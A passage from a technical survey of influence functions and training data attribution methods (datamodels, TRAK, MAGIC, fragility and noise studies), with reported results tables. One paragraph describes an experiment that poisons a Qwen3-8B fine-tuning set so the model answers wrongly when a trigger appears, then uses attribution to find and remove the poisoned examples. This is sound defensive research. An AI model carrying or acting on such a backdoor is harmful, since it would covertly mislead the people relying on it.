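*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2022) studies a case in which the linear approximation is provably accurate. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and only the first layer is trained, using squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the initial weights. In a wide enough network, each weight moves so little that the Jacobian features hardly change, and training gives nearly the same predictions as kernel ridge regression.

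They proved that, with high probability, the kernel's prediction for leave-one-out retraining comes within any chosen error ε of the true value if the network is wide enough. The required width grows like n⁸/(ε²λ⁶), with further factors for the size of the initial weights and the probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁸ alone is 10²⁴. The experiments needed far less:

| Hidden units | Pearson correlation, MNIST | Pearson correlation, CIFAR-10 |
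|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| 80,000 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

These correlations compare retraining with the exact kernel formula for removal. The ordinary influence function did much worse when the penalty was weak. Leaving out a small second-order term, Zhang and Zhang showed that its relative error is at least

λₘᵢₙ / (λₘᵢₙ + λ)

where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. With λ equal to λₘᵢₙ, the formula misses at least half of the effect, and as λ goes to zero it misses all of it. The residual factor explains this. The formula uses the residual of a model that has seen the example, and a weak penalty lets the model make that residual tiny. The formula was also more accurate for examples in dense regions of the data, where similar examples keep the prediction in place after a removal.

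Later results do not require extreme width. The identity of Geertsema and Geertsema holds at any width, and so does the convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, subject to its other assumptions. The 2022 bound is still useful because it explains why weak regularisation makes influence functions fail, a pattern that Basu, Pope and Feizi had observed only in experiments.

### Fitting a line to retrained models

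Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, assume a different kind of linearity and use no gradients. The method trains many networks on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a network's output from the set of examples it was trained on. Each example's coefficient estimates how much including that example changes the output on average. The original study used about a million networks.

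In the one-parameter model, we can fit a datamodel to the query loss over the six two-target subsets. The coefficients for including targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 are 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the fit explains 96% of the variance. The influence function gives changes of −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5 for removing the same targets. Once the signs are reversed, the datamodel's effects are exactly twice as large, because each target has twice the weight in a set of two that it has in a set of four.

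Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain why a linear fit works for deep networks, which isn't obvious. They split the output, as a function of the training subset, into a constant, the effects of single examples, and the interactions within pairs and larger groups. These parts are uncorrelated when each example enters the subset independently, so the best linear fit recovers the average effects of single examples, and its squared error is the total size of all the interactions.

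Interactions between training examples can be measured through noise stability, the average product of the outputs of two networks trained on subsets with overlap of strength ρ. Single examples contribute to this average in proportion to ρ, pairs in proportion to ρ², and so on. Training networks at several values of ρ and fitting a polynomial separates these contributions, and the number of networks needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If test behaviour depends little on the exact choice of subset, the interactions must be small.

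In a test on 1,000 queries, the interactions made up less than a tenth of the total for almost half of the queries. The fit was best for queries that the networks classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and much worse near the decision boundary. But the total includes the constant part, so a query counts as a good fit if its output is large and barely varies, even if that variation isn't linear.

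How well a linear approximation works also depends on the choice of output. Suppose a network recognises a query whenever its training set contains more than ten of 20 related images. If 18 are present, removing any one changes nothing, but removing nine makes the network fail, so the sum of the individual effects badly underestimates the group effect. Saunshi and colleagues show that in a smoother version of this example, the log-odds of the correct label can be exactly linear even though the probability saturates. Ilyas and colleagues had fitted their datamodels to a margin similar to these log-odds, which may be one reason a linear fit worked.

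### TRAK

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, aims to make the same predictions from far fewer networks by using the tangent. It computes the gradient of the margin for each example, compresses the gradients to k dimensions with a random matrix, and applies the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed features. It then averages over several trained networks and sets small scores to zero. In the 2023 experiments, increasing k first raised the linear datamodeling score and then lowered it. Park and colleagues suggest that a small k acts as regularisation, and they found that the best k grew with the number of networks.

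*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error of each step for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Replacing the model with its tangent adds an error of the same order as the influence, so the predicted sizes can be badly wrong. Predictions for large influences still stay well above those for small ones unless k is too small. The table shows this for a nonlinear three-class classifier with 200 parameters. The "related" column uses the training example itself as the query, and the "unrelated" column uses an independent query.

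| Method | Related, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Tangent only | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated examples outscore related ones. Compression shrinks related scores to about k/d of their original size, where d is the number of parameters, but unrelated scores only to about √(k/d). Deep networks usually have far more parameters than examples, and the main theorems don't cover that case. Park and colleagues' finding that a larger k can hurt suggests that the trade-off is different for these networks.

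### Features that depend on the data

The main objection to the linearised account is that networks learn their features. The kernel at the end of training reflects the features learned from the full dataset, but a network trained on different data might learn others. Suppose a network learned to detect stripes from fifty photographs of zebras. Without those photographs, it might never develop a stripe detector. The linearised model keeps the detector and predicts only how the network would use it differently without them.

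This is probably a minor problem for one ordinary example among many thousands, since the network would usually learn the same features from other examples. It is more serious for rare examples and for whole groups. The experiments that support the tangent most strongly don't test for it, because Geertsema and Geertsema refitted from trained parameters, with the features already in place, and Zhang and Zhang used networks so wide that the features barely changed. TRAK's averaging reduces the dependence on any one seed, but every kernel in the average comes from a network that has already been trained.

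Differentiating through the whole training run includes, to first order, each example's effect on the features. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) did this for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and predicted the losses of networks retrained without a random 1% of the data. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods tested, which included TRAK and the influence functions of Grosse and colleagues. MAGIC also adds up one score per removed example, so its accuracy shows that a network's response to its data can be nearly linear even when a linear approximation taken at the end of training predicts it poorly.

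However, freezing the features accounts for only part of the gap. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initial parameters and batch order fixed and asked how that run would have changed. The older methods estimate an average over runs, so even with an exact kernel they would have missed the part of the response specific to one seed. They also approximate the kernel or the Hessian, which adds more error.

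## Do the estimates predict what retraining does?

The accounts differ on whether influence estimates should match leave-one-out retraining. The classical account predicts a match, apart from the error of linear extrapolation. On the PBRF account, the two need not match, because the formula describes a local change to a finished model. The distributional account predicts a match only on average over many training runs. When an experiment finds low agreement, the formula may have failed, it may estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures, or the test may be too noisy to show whether the two agree.

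### The fragility study

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks ranging from a tiny classifier for the Iris flower dataset to ResNet-50. Like Koh and Liang, they removed one example, trained the finished model a little further, and recorded the change in loss on a query. The extra training lasted 7,500 steps on Iris (after the original 60,000), 6% of the original steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two epochs on ImageNet.

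The Iris networks were small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. In a deeper network, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Basu and colleagues attributed the errors partly to curvature, because the largest curvature grew with depth and linear extrapolation is less accurate when the loss curves sharply.

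Seed noise can't explain the Iris results, because retraining started from the finished parameters and used the full dataset at every step, so neither the initialization nor the batch order varied. But 7,500 steps may be too few for a removal to take full effect in nearly flat directions. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. The inverse of the damped Hessian multiplies gradients in flat directions by 1,000. The low correlation could therefore mean that the formula failed, or that it predicted the result of a longer retraining than the one they ran.

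For the larger networks, the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a query were removed. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
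| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations generally fell with depth. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks. With only 40 removals, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

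The correlation also depended on the choice of images. In the small CNN, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, and it dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed images from the 30th percentile of the influence scores instead of the top. Noise would produce this drop, because it easily hides differences between small effects.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two queries were below 0.15. As a check, Basu and colleagues trained the same model for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. A change common to all the retrained models wouldn't affect a correlation, but training in a different random order could change each model by a different amount, so noise is a plausible explanation for the ImageNet result. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images to get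 a clearer signal, but the correlations in their preliminary group tests with ResNet-18 didn't exceed 0.21.

For the large networks, they estimated the inverse Hessian with the same kind of stochastic solver as Koh and Liang, so their results are weaker evidence about newer, more accurate methods.

### A second look at the procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They suggested that the earlier pattern came from too few repetitions.

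The repetition was probably an easier test, though, because it retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the lower layers frozen, the problem is convex however deep the network is. The repetition shows that single Iris runs are unreliable, but it doesn't show that depth doesn't make the estimates worse when the whole network is retrained.

Epifano and colleagues replicated the result for larger networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a significant correlation between the estimates and the effects of retraining only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. The correlations for LeNet and VGG13 were much lower.

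They also questioned whether retraining from the finished parameters is a good way to measure an example's effect. On Iris, the query loss settled smoothly after an example was removed, but on MNIST it jumped around, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the measured change includes the effect of that move as well as the effect of removing the example.

Epifano and colleagues also object to the use of rank correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the estimates matched the relative sizes of the actual changes in only one. This is a good reason to distrust a high rank correlation, but it can't explain low ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had not found where or why the procedure fails.

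### How many runs a single example needs

Suppose a measurement has standard deviation σ across seeds, and removing an example shifts its mean by δ × σ. If we train n models with the example and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). To detect the shift with 80% power at the 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). This gives

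n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Runs needed with the example, and again without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

A correlation pools many examples, so it doesn't require every effect to be detectable, but noise still pulls it towards zero. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.01σ, and we train ten models without each example. Even a method that predicted every true effect perfectly would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.03 with the measured effects.

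Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise in small image classifiers in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They removed training images one at a time. For each image, they collected 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten seeds. They then tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero for each pair of training image and query.

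| Network and training data | Source of randomness | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN, 150 MNIST images | Batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer CNN, 150 MNIST images | Initialisation | 0.331 |
| Two-layer CNN, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initialisation | 0.692 |
| Two-layer CNN, all of MNIST | Initialisation | 0.761 |
| Vision transformer, 150 MNIST images | Batch order | 0.786 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often dominates the effect of a single image, and that more of this noise comes from initialisation than from batch order. They found some image pairs with consistent effects in every CNN experiment, but practically none with the vision transformer.

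Their p-values may exaggerate the problem. If removal had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, and real effects would lower it. Averages of 0.69 and above suggest that the test was too conservative, probably because it treated the models with and without an image as independent even though they shared initial parameters. The spread between seeds was large, but a test that compared runs with the same initial parameters might have detected more of the effects.

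Noise caused only some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues averaged both the influence estimates and the retraining effects over the 50 models, and the averages still didn't correlate. When they kept only the pairs with statistically significant retraining effects, the correlation rose but remained weak. The estimates did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the training image. They concluded that influence functions capture a local change to the model, while leave-one-out retraining produces a global one.

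Mlodozeniec and colleagues emphasize noise more, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". They argue that removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that detecting the change takes many training runs. They report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

A close match after removing one example is weak evidence on its own, because if the distributions with and without that example are nearly identical, a method that always predicted no change would match almost as well. The results on UCI Concrete are more informative because part of the dataset was removed instead of one example. On MNIST, influence functions were used to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement, and retraining confirmed the reduction. These experiments support the claim that attribution methods can predict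 changes in a distribution, at least in small networks, while the noise argument alone shows only that a good method could score badly.

### Larger removals and shared seeds

Removing more data, as the linear datamodeling score (LDS) does, makes the effect easier to detect. If the individual effects are independent and average zero, removing k examples typically changes the measurement √k times as much as removing one, so the number of runs needed falls by a factor of k. With individual effects of 0.01σ, detecting the effect of removing a group of 100 examples takes 1,570 runs with the group and 1,570 without it, while a group of 10,000 takes 16 of each.

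But removing a group tests a different prediction from removing a single example, because the estimate for a group is a sum of individual scores. The error bounds for group removal show that this sum can become less accurate as the group grows. Accurate group predictions also don't imply that most of the individual scores are right. Suppose 1% of the examples account for 90% of the variance in group effects. A method that predicted the effects of those examples perfectly and scored every other example zero would still reach a correlation of about 0.95 with the actual group effects.

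The other way is to reduce the noise by using the same seed to train with and without the example. In the one-parameter model with random starting points and only ten training steps, removing the target 2 raises the mean of θ by 0.18, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.35 with the target and 0.46 without it. With independent starting points, we'd need about 80 runs of each kind to detect the change. If each pair of runs shares a starting point, the difference within a pair has mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.11, so a few pairs are enough.

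If the measurements from paired runs have correlation ρ and equal variance, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.99 would reduce 157,000 runs to 1,570. Pairing may help much less with deep networks, because runs that start identically can drift apart during training.

Averaging over many shared seeds still measures the average effect of removal. A test with only one seed, like the one for MAGIC, measures the effect on that run, including any switch to another minimum.

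### When exact answers disagree

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues avoided noise altogether in their main experiment. They define influence by the behaviour measured, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that follows. Two methods that differ in any of these can rank examples differently even if both calculations are exact. They call this "specification mismatch" and use "approximation error" only for the difference between an estimate and the exact answer to the same question.

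The researchers trained a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images. This model has a single optimum, which they could find almost exactly. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images under different choices and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They then repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 images.

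| Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query loss and query logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

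The logit is the network's raw score for a class. The hard margin is the logit minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin always rises when the loss falls, so it gives the same ranking as the loss. A τ of 0.408 means about 30% of pairs changed order when Li and colleagues measured the logit instead of the loss.

In this convex model, a small change in weight and a full removal rank examples almost identically, so the choice of intervention mattered less than it appears from the table. If the training loss is an average, each of the 20,000 images has a weight of 0.00005, so an extra weight of 0.001 is like adding 20 copies of one image. With an extra weight of 0.00001, equivalent to a fifth of a copy, τ was 0.980.

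Changing the training process had the largest effect, but the top 5% of images ranked by one gradient step and by the inverse Hessian still overlapped by 38%, compared with 5% expected by chance. The difference between these rankings may help explain the earlier low correlations. Basu and colleagues trained for much longer than five steps but stopped well short of full retraining, so their reference may have differed from both rankings. The difference between the rankings also casts doubt on the influence estimates of Nguyen and colleagues. Those estimates were close in magnitude to plain gradient dot products, so the inverse-Hessian calculation may have included little of the curvature.

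On CIFAR-10, the near-zero agreement between removal and extra weight is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues adjusted the signs so that the two effects should agree, but the effects agreed for only 5% to 11% of the images, far below the 50% expected by chance. Further training of an unconverged network would produce this pattern if it moved the query loss in the same direction whether an image lost or gained weight, because the sign adjustment would then make the two effects look opposite. The result may therefore reflect unfinished training (the non-convergence gap in the PBRF account) more than a real difference between the interventions.

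Li and colleagues then compared approximate and exact answers to the same question on FashionMNIST. For a single gradient step, the linear estimate of the change in query loss became less accurate as the step size grew from 0.01 to 1. The estimate for the logit stayed accurate, because a logit in logistic regression is linear in the parameters. The inverse-Hessian estimate became less accurate as the extra weight grew from 0.00001 to 0.1. The general pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

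In the one-parameter model, which of the two kinds of disagreement we have depends on the question we ask. For a query with target 2.5, the influence function predicts that removing the target 6 lowers the query loss by 0.375. Retraining without it moves θ from 3 to 2, which is equally far from 2.5, so the loss doesn't change. This is an approximation error if we want the effect of full removal, but if we want the effect of a tiny change in weight, the derivative is exact and retraining is the wrong reference.

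The choice of which behaviour to measure also affected the results of removing data from larger models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on a dataset in which 10% of the examples trained it to answer incorrectly when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They ranked the examples with TracIn, measuring the logit of the target answer. After they removed the top 10% and retrained, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing exactly the harmful examples. Ranking by the loss on the whole response identified the harmful examples much less reliably. TracIn isn't an influence function in the sense used here, but the experiment shows that a ranking based on a poor choice of measurement can miss a group of examples with a large and reproducible effect.

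### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would need training examples with a wide range of predicted influence and a network small enough to train thousands of times. For each example, researchers would train many pairs of models, one with the example and one without it, using the same seed for both. They would remove the example by setting its weight to zero, so that the other examples keep their places in the batches. They would then split the seeds in half, average the example's effects within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across examples.

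This correlation measures the noise without using any influence estimate. If it is near zero, the test can't show whether the formula works. If it is 0.5, averaging over all the seeds gives a reliability of about 0.67, and even a perfect method could reach a correlation of at most about √0.67 = 0.82 with the retraining results. If the formula scored well below that limit, noise alone couldn't explain the gap.

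To find out why the estimates don't match retraining, researchers could compute the formula with an accurate inverse Hessian and compare the results with the effects of smaller changes to the same models, such as the PBRF or further training with the example's weight reduced by 1%. If the formula predicted those effects but not the effects of retraining, it would be measuring something other than what retraining does. If it failed to predict the effects of the small changes too, the formula or its calculation would be wrong. Bae and colleagues made part of this comparison in 2022, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged over seeds, but neither group did both.

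## Does an example's influence survive long training?

A derivative can predict the effect of removing an example only if the difference between training runs with and without it stays roughly proportional to the change in the example's weight. Some researchers argue that small differences between runs grow so quickly that these predictions soon fail. But others have used a derivative to predict the results of complete retraining almost perfectly.

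### Four assumptions with repairs and one without

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Andrea Schioppa and colleagues examine five assumptions behind influence estimates. They judge that four of them can be repaired:

- Convexity: the implicit function theorem makes it unnecessary. Their version also covers training that stopped early, because it follows the point where the gradient keeps its original value instead of the point where it is zero. In the one-parameter model stopped at 2.5, removing the target 6 then changes θ by −1.17, the same as the PBRF without damping.
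- An invertible Hessian: their ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5, far too negative for regularisation of about 0.0001 to offset. They keep only the directions with the largest curvatures, positive or negative, and hold the parameters fixed in the others.
- A final model that doesn't depend on the path of training: the unrolled derivative follows that path.
- Steps whose contributions simply add up, as in TracIn: the unrolled derivative also carries the effect of each step through the later ones.

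The fifth assumption is that the final parameters change in proportion to ε. Schioppa and colleagues think that this one fails as training continues.

### How fast two runs can separate

Suppose two runs share their starting point and batches, but one gives example k slightly less weight. Let dₜ be the distance between their parameters after t steps. The lower weight changes the gradient by at most C × ε, where C is the largest size of the example's gradient. The two runs are also at different points, which changes the gradient by at most A × dₜ, where A is the largest curvature in absolute value. Therefore

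dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηA) × dₜ + η × C × ε

Starting from d₀ = 0, this adds up over T steps to

d_T ≤ (C × ε / A) × [(1 + ηA)ᵀ − 1]

For small steps, the bound grows roughly like e^(AηT). Schioppa and colleagues prove a looser bound for step sizes that can vary, and it is also exponential in the sum of the step sizes.

The runs can separate much more slowly than the upper bound allows. In the one-parameter run that starts at 3, with A = 1, C = 3 and 50 steps of size 0.1, the bound allows a difference of 349 × ε, but the actual response has a magnitude of only 2.98. The bound treats all curvature as if it pushed the runs apart, but positive curvature pulls them together.

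Negative curvature pushes the two runs apart. Suppose a run starts at 0.01 in the double well from the section on transport maps, which has minima at ±1 and a barrier at 0. If removing an example shifts the start to 0.011, the gap between the runs grows from 0.001 to a peak of 0.037 by the time the step sizes add up to 8.5, then shrinks to almost nothing as both runs settle at 1. The derivative predicts a peak of 0.038. But if the removal shifts the start to −0.01, the run ends at −1. The derivative at the end of training then predicts almost no change, when the actual change is −2.

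The derivative can therefore be accurate even if the difference between the two runs grows rapidly, as long as that difference stays proportional to ε. A first-order prediction fails when the difference is so large that the curvature differs substantially between the runs.

### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues tested their argument on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They continued training from a checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples. After a quick initial separation, the runs moved apart exponentially. For BERT, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of the summed step sizes, depending on ε.

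The dependence on ε is more worrying. If the difference were proportional to ε, changing ε would multiply the distance by a constant and leave its growth rate the same. The growth rate instead varied with ε, which suggests that at least some of the weight changes were too large for a derivative to approximate their effects. But distance in parameter space can exaggerate the problem because it includes movements that barely affect the outputs.

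They then lowered the weights of 32 training examples, one at a time, and recorded the change in loss on 16 queries after each further training step. They correlated these changes with influence scores computed once, at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and declined more slowly. BERT's correlation also declined more slowly with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the Adam optimiser.

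Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps and that testing them against full retraining is a mistake. The fading experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that scores from one checkpoint can go out of date even if a derivative through all the steps would still be accurate. This is because the scores contain no information about the gradients and curvatures later in the run.

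Short-lived influence can still be useful. To correct a misclassified input, the researchers found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the input's correct label, and fine-tuned on them for up to 50 steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the wrongly predicted class. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Fine-tuning on examples that opposed the wrong prediction also worked on BERT but failed on the ResNet, where only 54% of those examples had the desired label.

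### Replaying training backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom test the derivative through the whole training run. Their method, MAGIC, fixes the initial parameters and batch order and computes the exact derivative with an algorithm called REPLAY. REPLAY extends the backward calculation described earlier to include the optimiser's running averages. It works back from the end of training and adds up each example's contributions from every step.

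In the one-parameter run that starts at 3, with a query target of 5, the last step contributes (−2) × 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 to the score of the target 6. Each earlier step contributes 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The ten contributions add up to 3.91, so MAGIC predicts that removing the target raises the query loss by a quarter of that, or 0.98. Repeating the ten steps without the target actually raises the loss by 1.23.

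REPLAY stores a small set of states and recomputes the others, so its memory use grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each query requires its own replay, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took about 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. TRAK and EK-FAC are more efficient for many queries, because their running time barely rises as queries are added.

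When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions. This is close to the 0.96 reported earlier for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the loss changes well, while the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because larger removals are further from the point where they took the derivative.

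### Training that a derivative can describe

MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Otherwise, doubling a small change in weight might not even roughly double its effect, and adding up individual scores could not predict the effect of removing examples.

Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Adam, for example, divides by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 when v is 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ to v inside the square root keeps the slope below 500. Ilyas and Engstrom make this kind of change for language models, and their ResNet uses a smoothed form of pooling. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand could make the measured run smooth enough, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those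 first steps.

The step size matters too. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from a single training step, completed the run, and compared the change in a query's loss with the change predicted by unrolling. All the models were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The table gives rank correlations for a formula that follows AdamW and for one that assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

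| Model and data | Step size | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
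| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the wrong optimiser in the formula made predictions much less accurate, but even the right one predicted poorly when the steps were large. Predictions were also better for examples removed near the end of the run, when errors had less time to accumulate. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. However, the SGD calculation they extended replaces the exact Hessian with products of gradients, which may cause some of the error. With a smaller step size, the parameters also move less over a run of the same length, which makes the method's task easier.

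### Validity while a model learns arithmetic

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, and the test used 200 problems that add and then multiply.

Differentiating through a full training run of the smaller model failed because the backward gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Even with a number format that has a larger range, the scores wouldn't predict the effect of removing a block of text. Removal can change the loss only modestly, so such a large derivative could be accurate only for a tiny change in the block's weight.

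The researchers also limited the size of the backward gradient at each step, which kept every score finite. The LDS was then 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With only 12 retrained models per seed, these values are too imprecise to distinguish a weak relationship from none. The limit also means that the scores are no longer the derivative of the run.

Short windows worked much better. For the larger model, the researchers started from four checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on new text, and differentiated only those steps. The median LDS was 0.991 at the checkpoint where the model solved no test problems, 0.863 where it solved 17, 0.992 where it solved 89, and 0.991 where it solved 174. A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows where they tried it. This supports the earlier distinction between a score from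 one checkpoint and a derivative through the following steps, although the dot product also leaves out curvature and the optimiser.

The training recipe determined whether even a short window worked. With 256 blocks per batch, the smaller model's LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Larger batches gave higher scores, but those windows also had fewer steps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of batch size and step count. Without a constant inside AdamW's square root, the scores were not finite. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96, but with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic, so a recipe that is smooth enough to differentiate can be too heavily damped to produce the ability the researcher wants to explain.

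### Influence that changes sign

An example's influence can also change because the network starts learning something different. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network that learns the features of plants and animals. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" initially helps it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, training on "dog" makes it worse on "sparrow", because the network must learn how birds differ from mammals.

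Retraining without "dog" and measuring the other losses throughout the run confirmed the pattern. In another test, the researchers removed examples only during short periods. Removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

They explain the peaks with the covariance account of influence. Suppose the distribution of models is split between two stages of learning, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Besides the covariance within each stage, there is then a contribution from the difference between the stages:

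p × (1 − p) × (difference in one example's average loss) × (difference in the other's)

If both differences are 1, this contribution equals 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. It is therefore largest midway through a transition, for the examples whose losses change most. If one loss rises while the other falls, the contribution is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

In the arithmetic models, worked solutions were most over-represented among the highest-influence blocks before accuracy rose, and isolated arithmetic facts were most over-represented while it was rising. Once the model solved most problems, both appeared among those blocks at rates much closer to their share of the data. This is consistent with an example's influence changing over training, although the three periods also differed in how much loss remained to explain. A score taken at the end of training could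 miss these changes even in a smooth run.

### The cost of many queries

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the number of replays. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. They estimate each query's scores from a few of these sums, which requires one extra forward pass of derivatives per replay.

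The best sums to measure depend on the goal. One of their methods, MAGE, minimises the total squared error of the scores, so queries with large scores dominate it. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the queries accounted for over 99% of the total squared size. Their other method, SPELL, weights every query equally, as the LDS does. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

| Replays | CIFAR-10, SPELL | CIFAR-10, random sums | TinyStories, SPELL | TinyStories, random sums |
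|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.335 | 0.246 | 0.393 | 0.319 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.545 | 0.454 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.909 | – | 0.995 | – |

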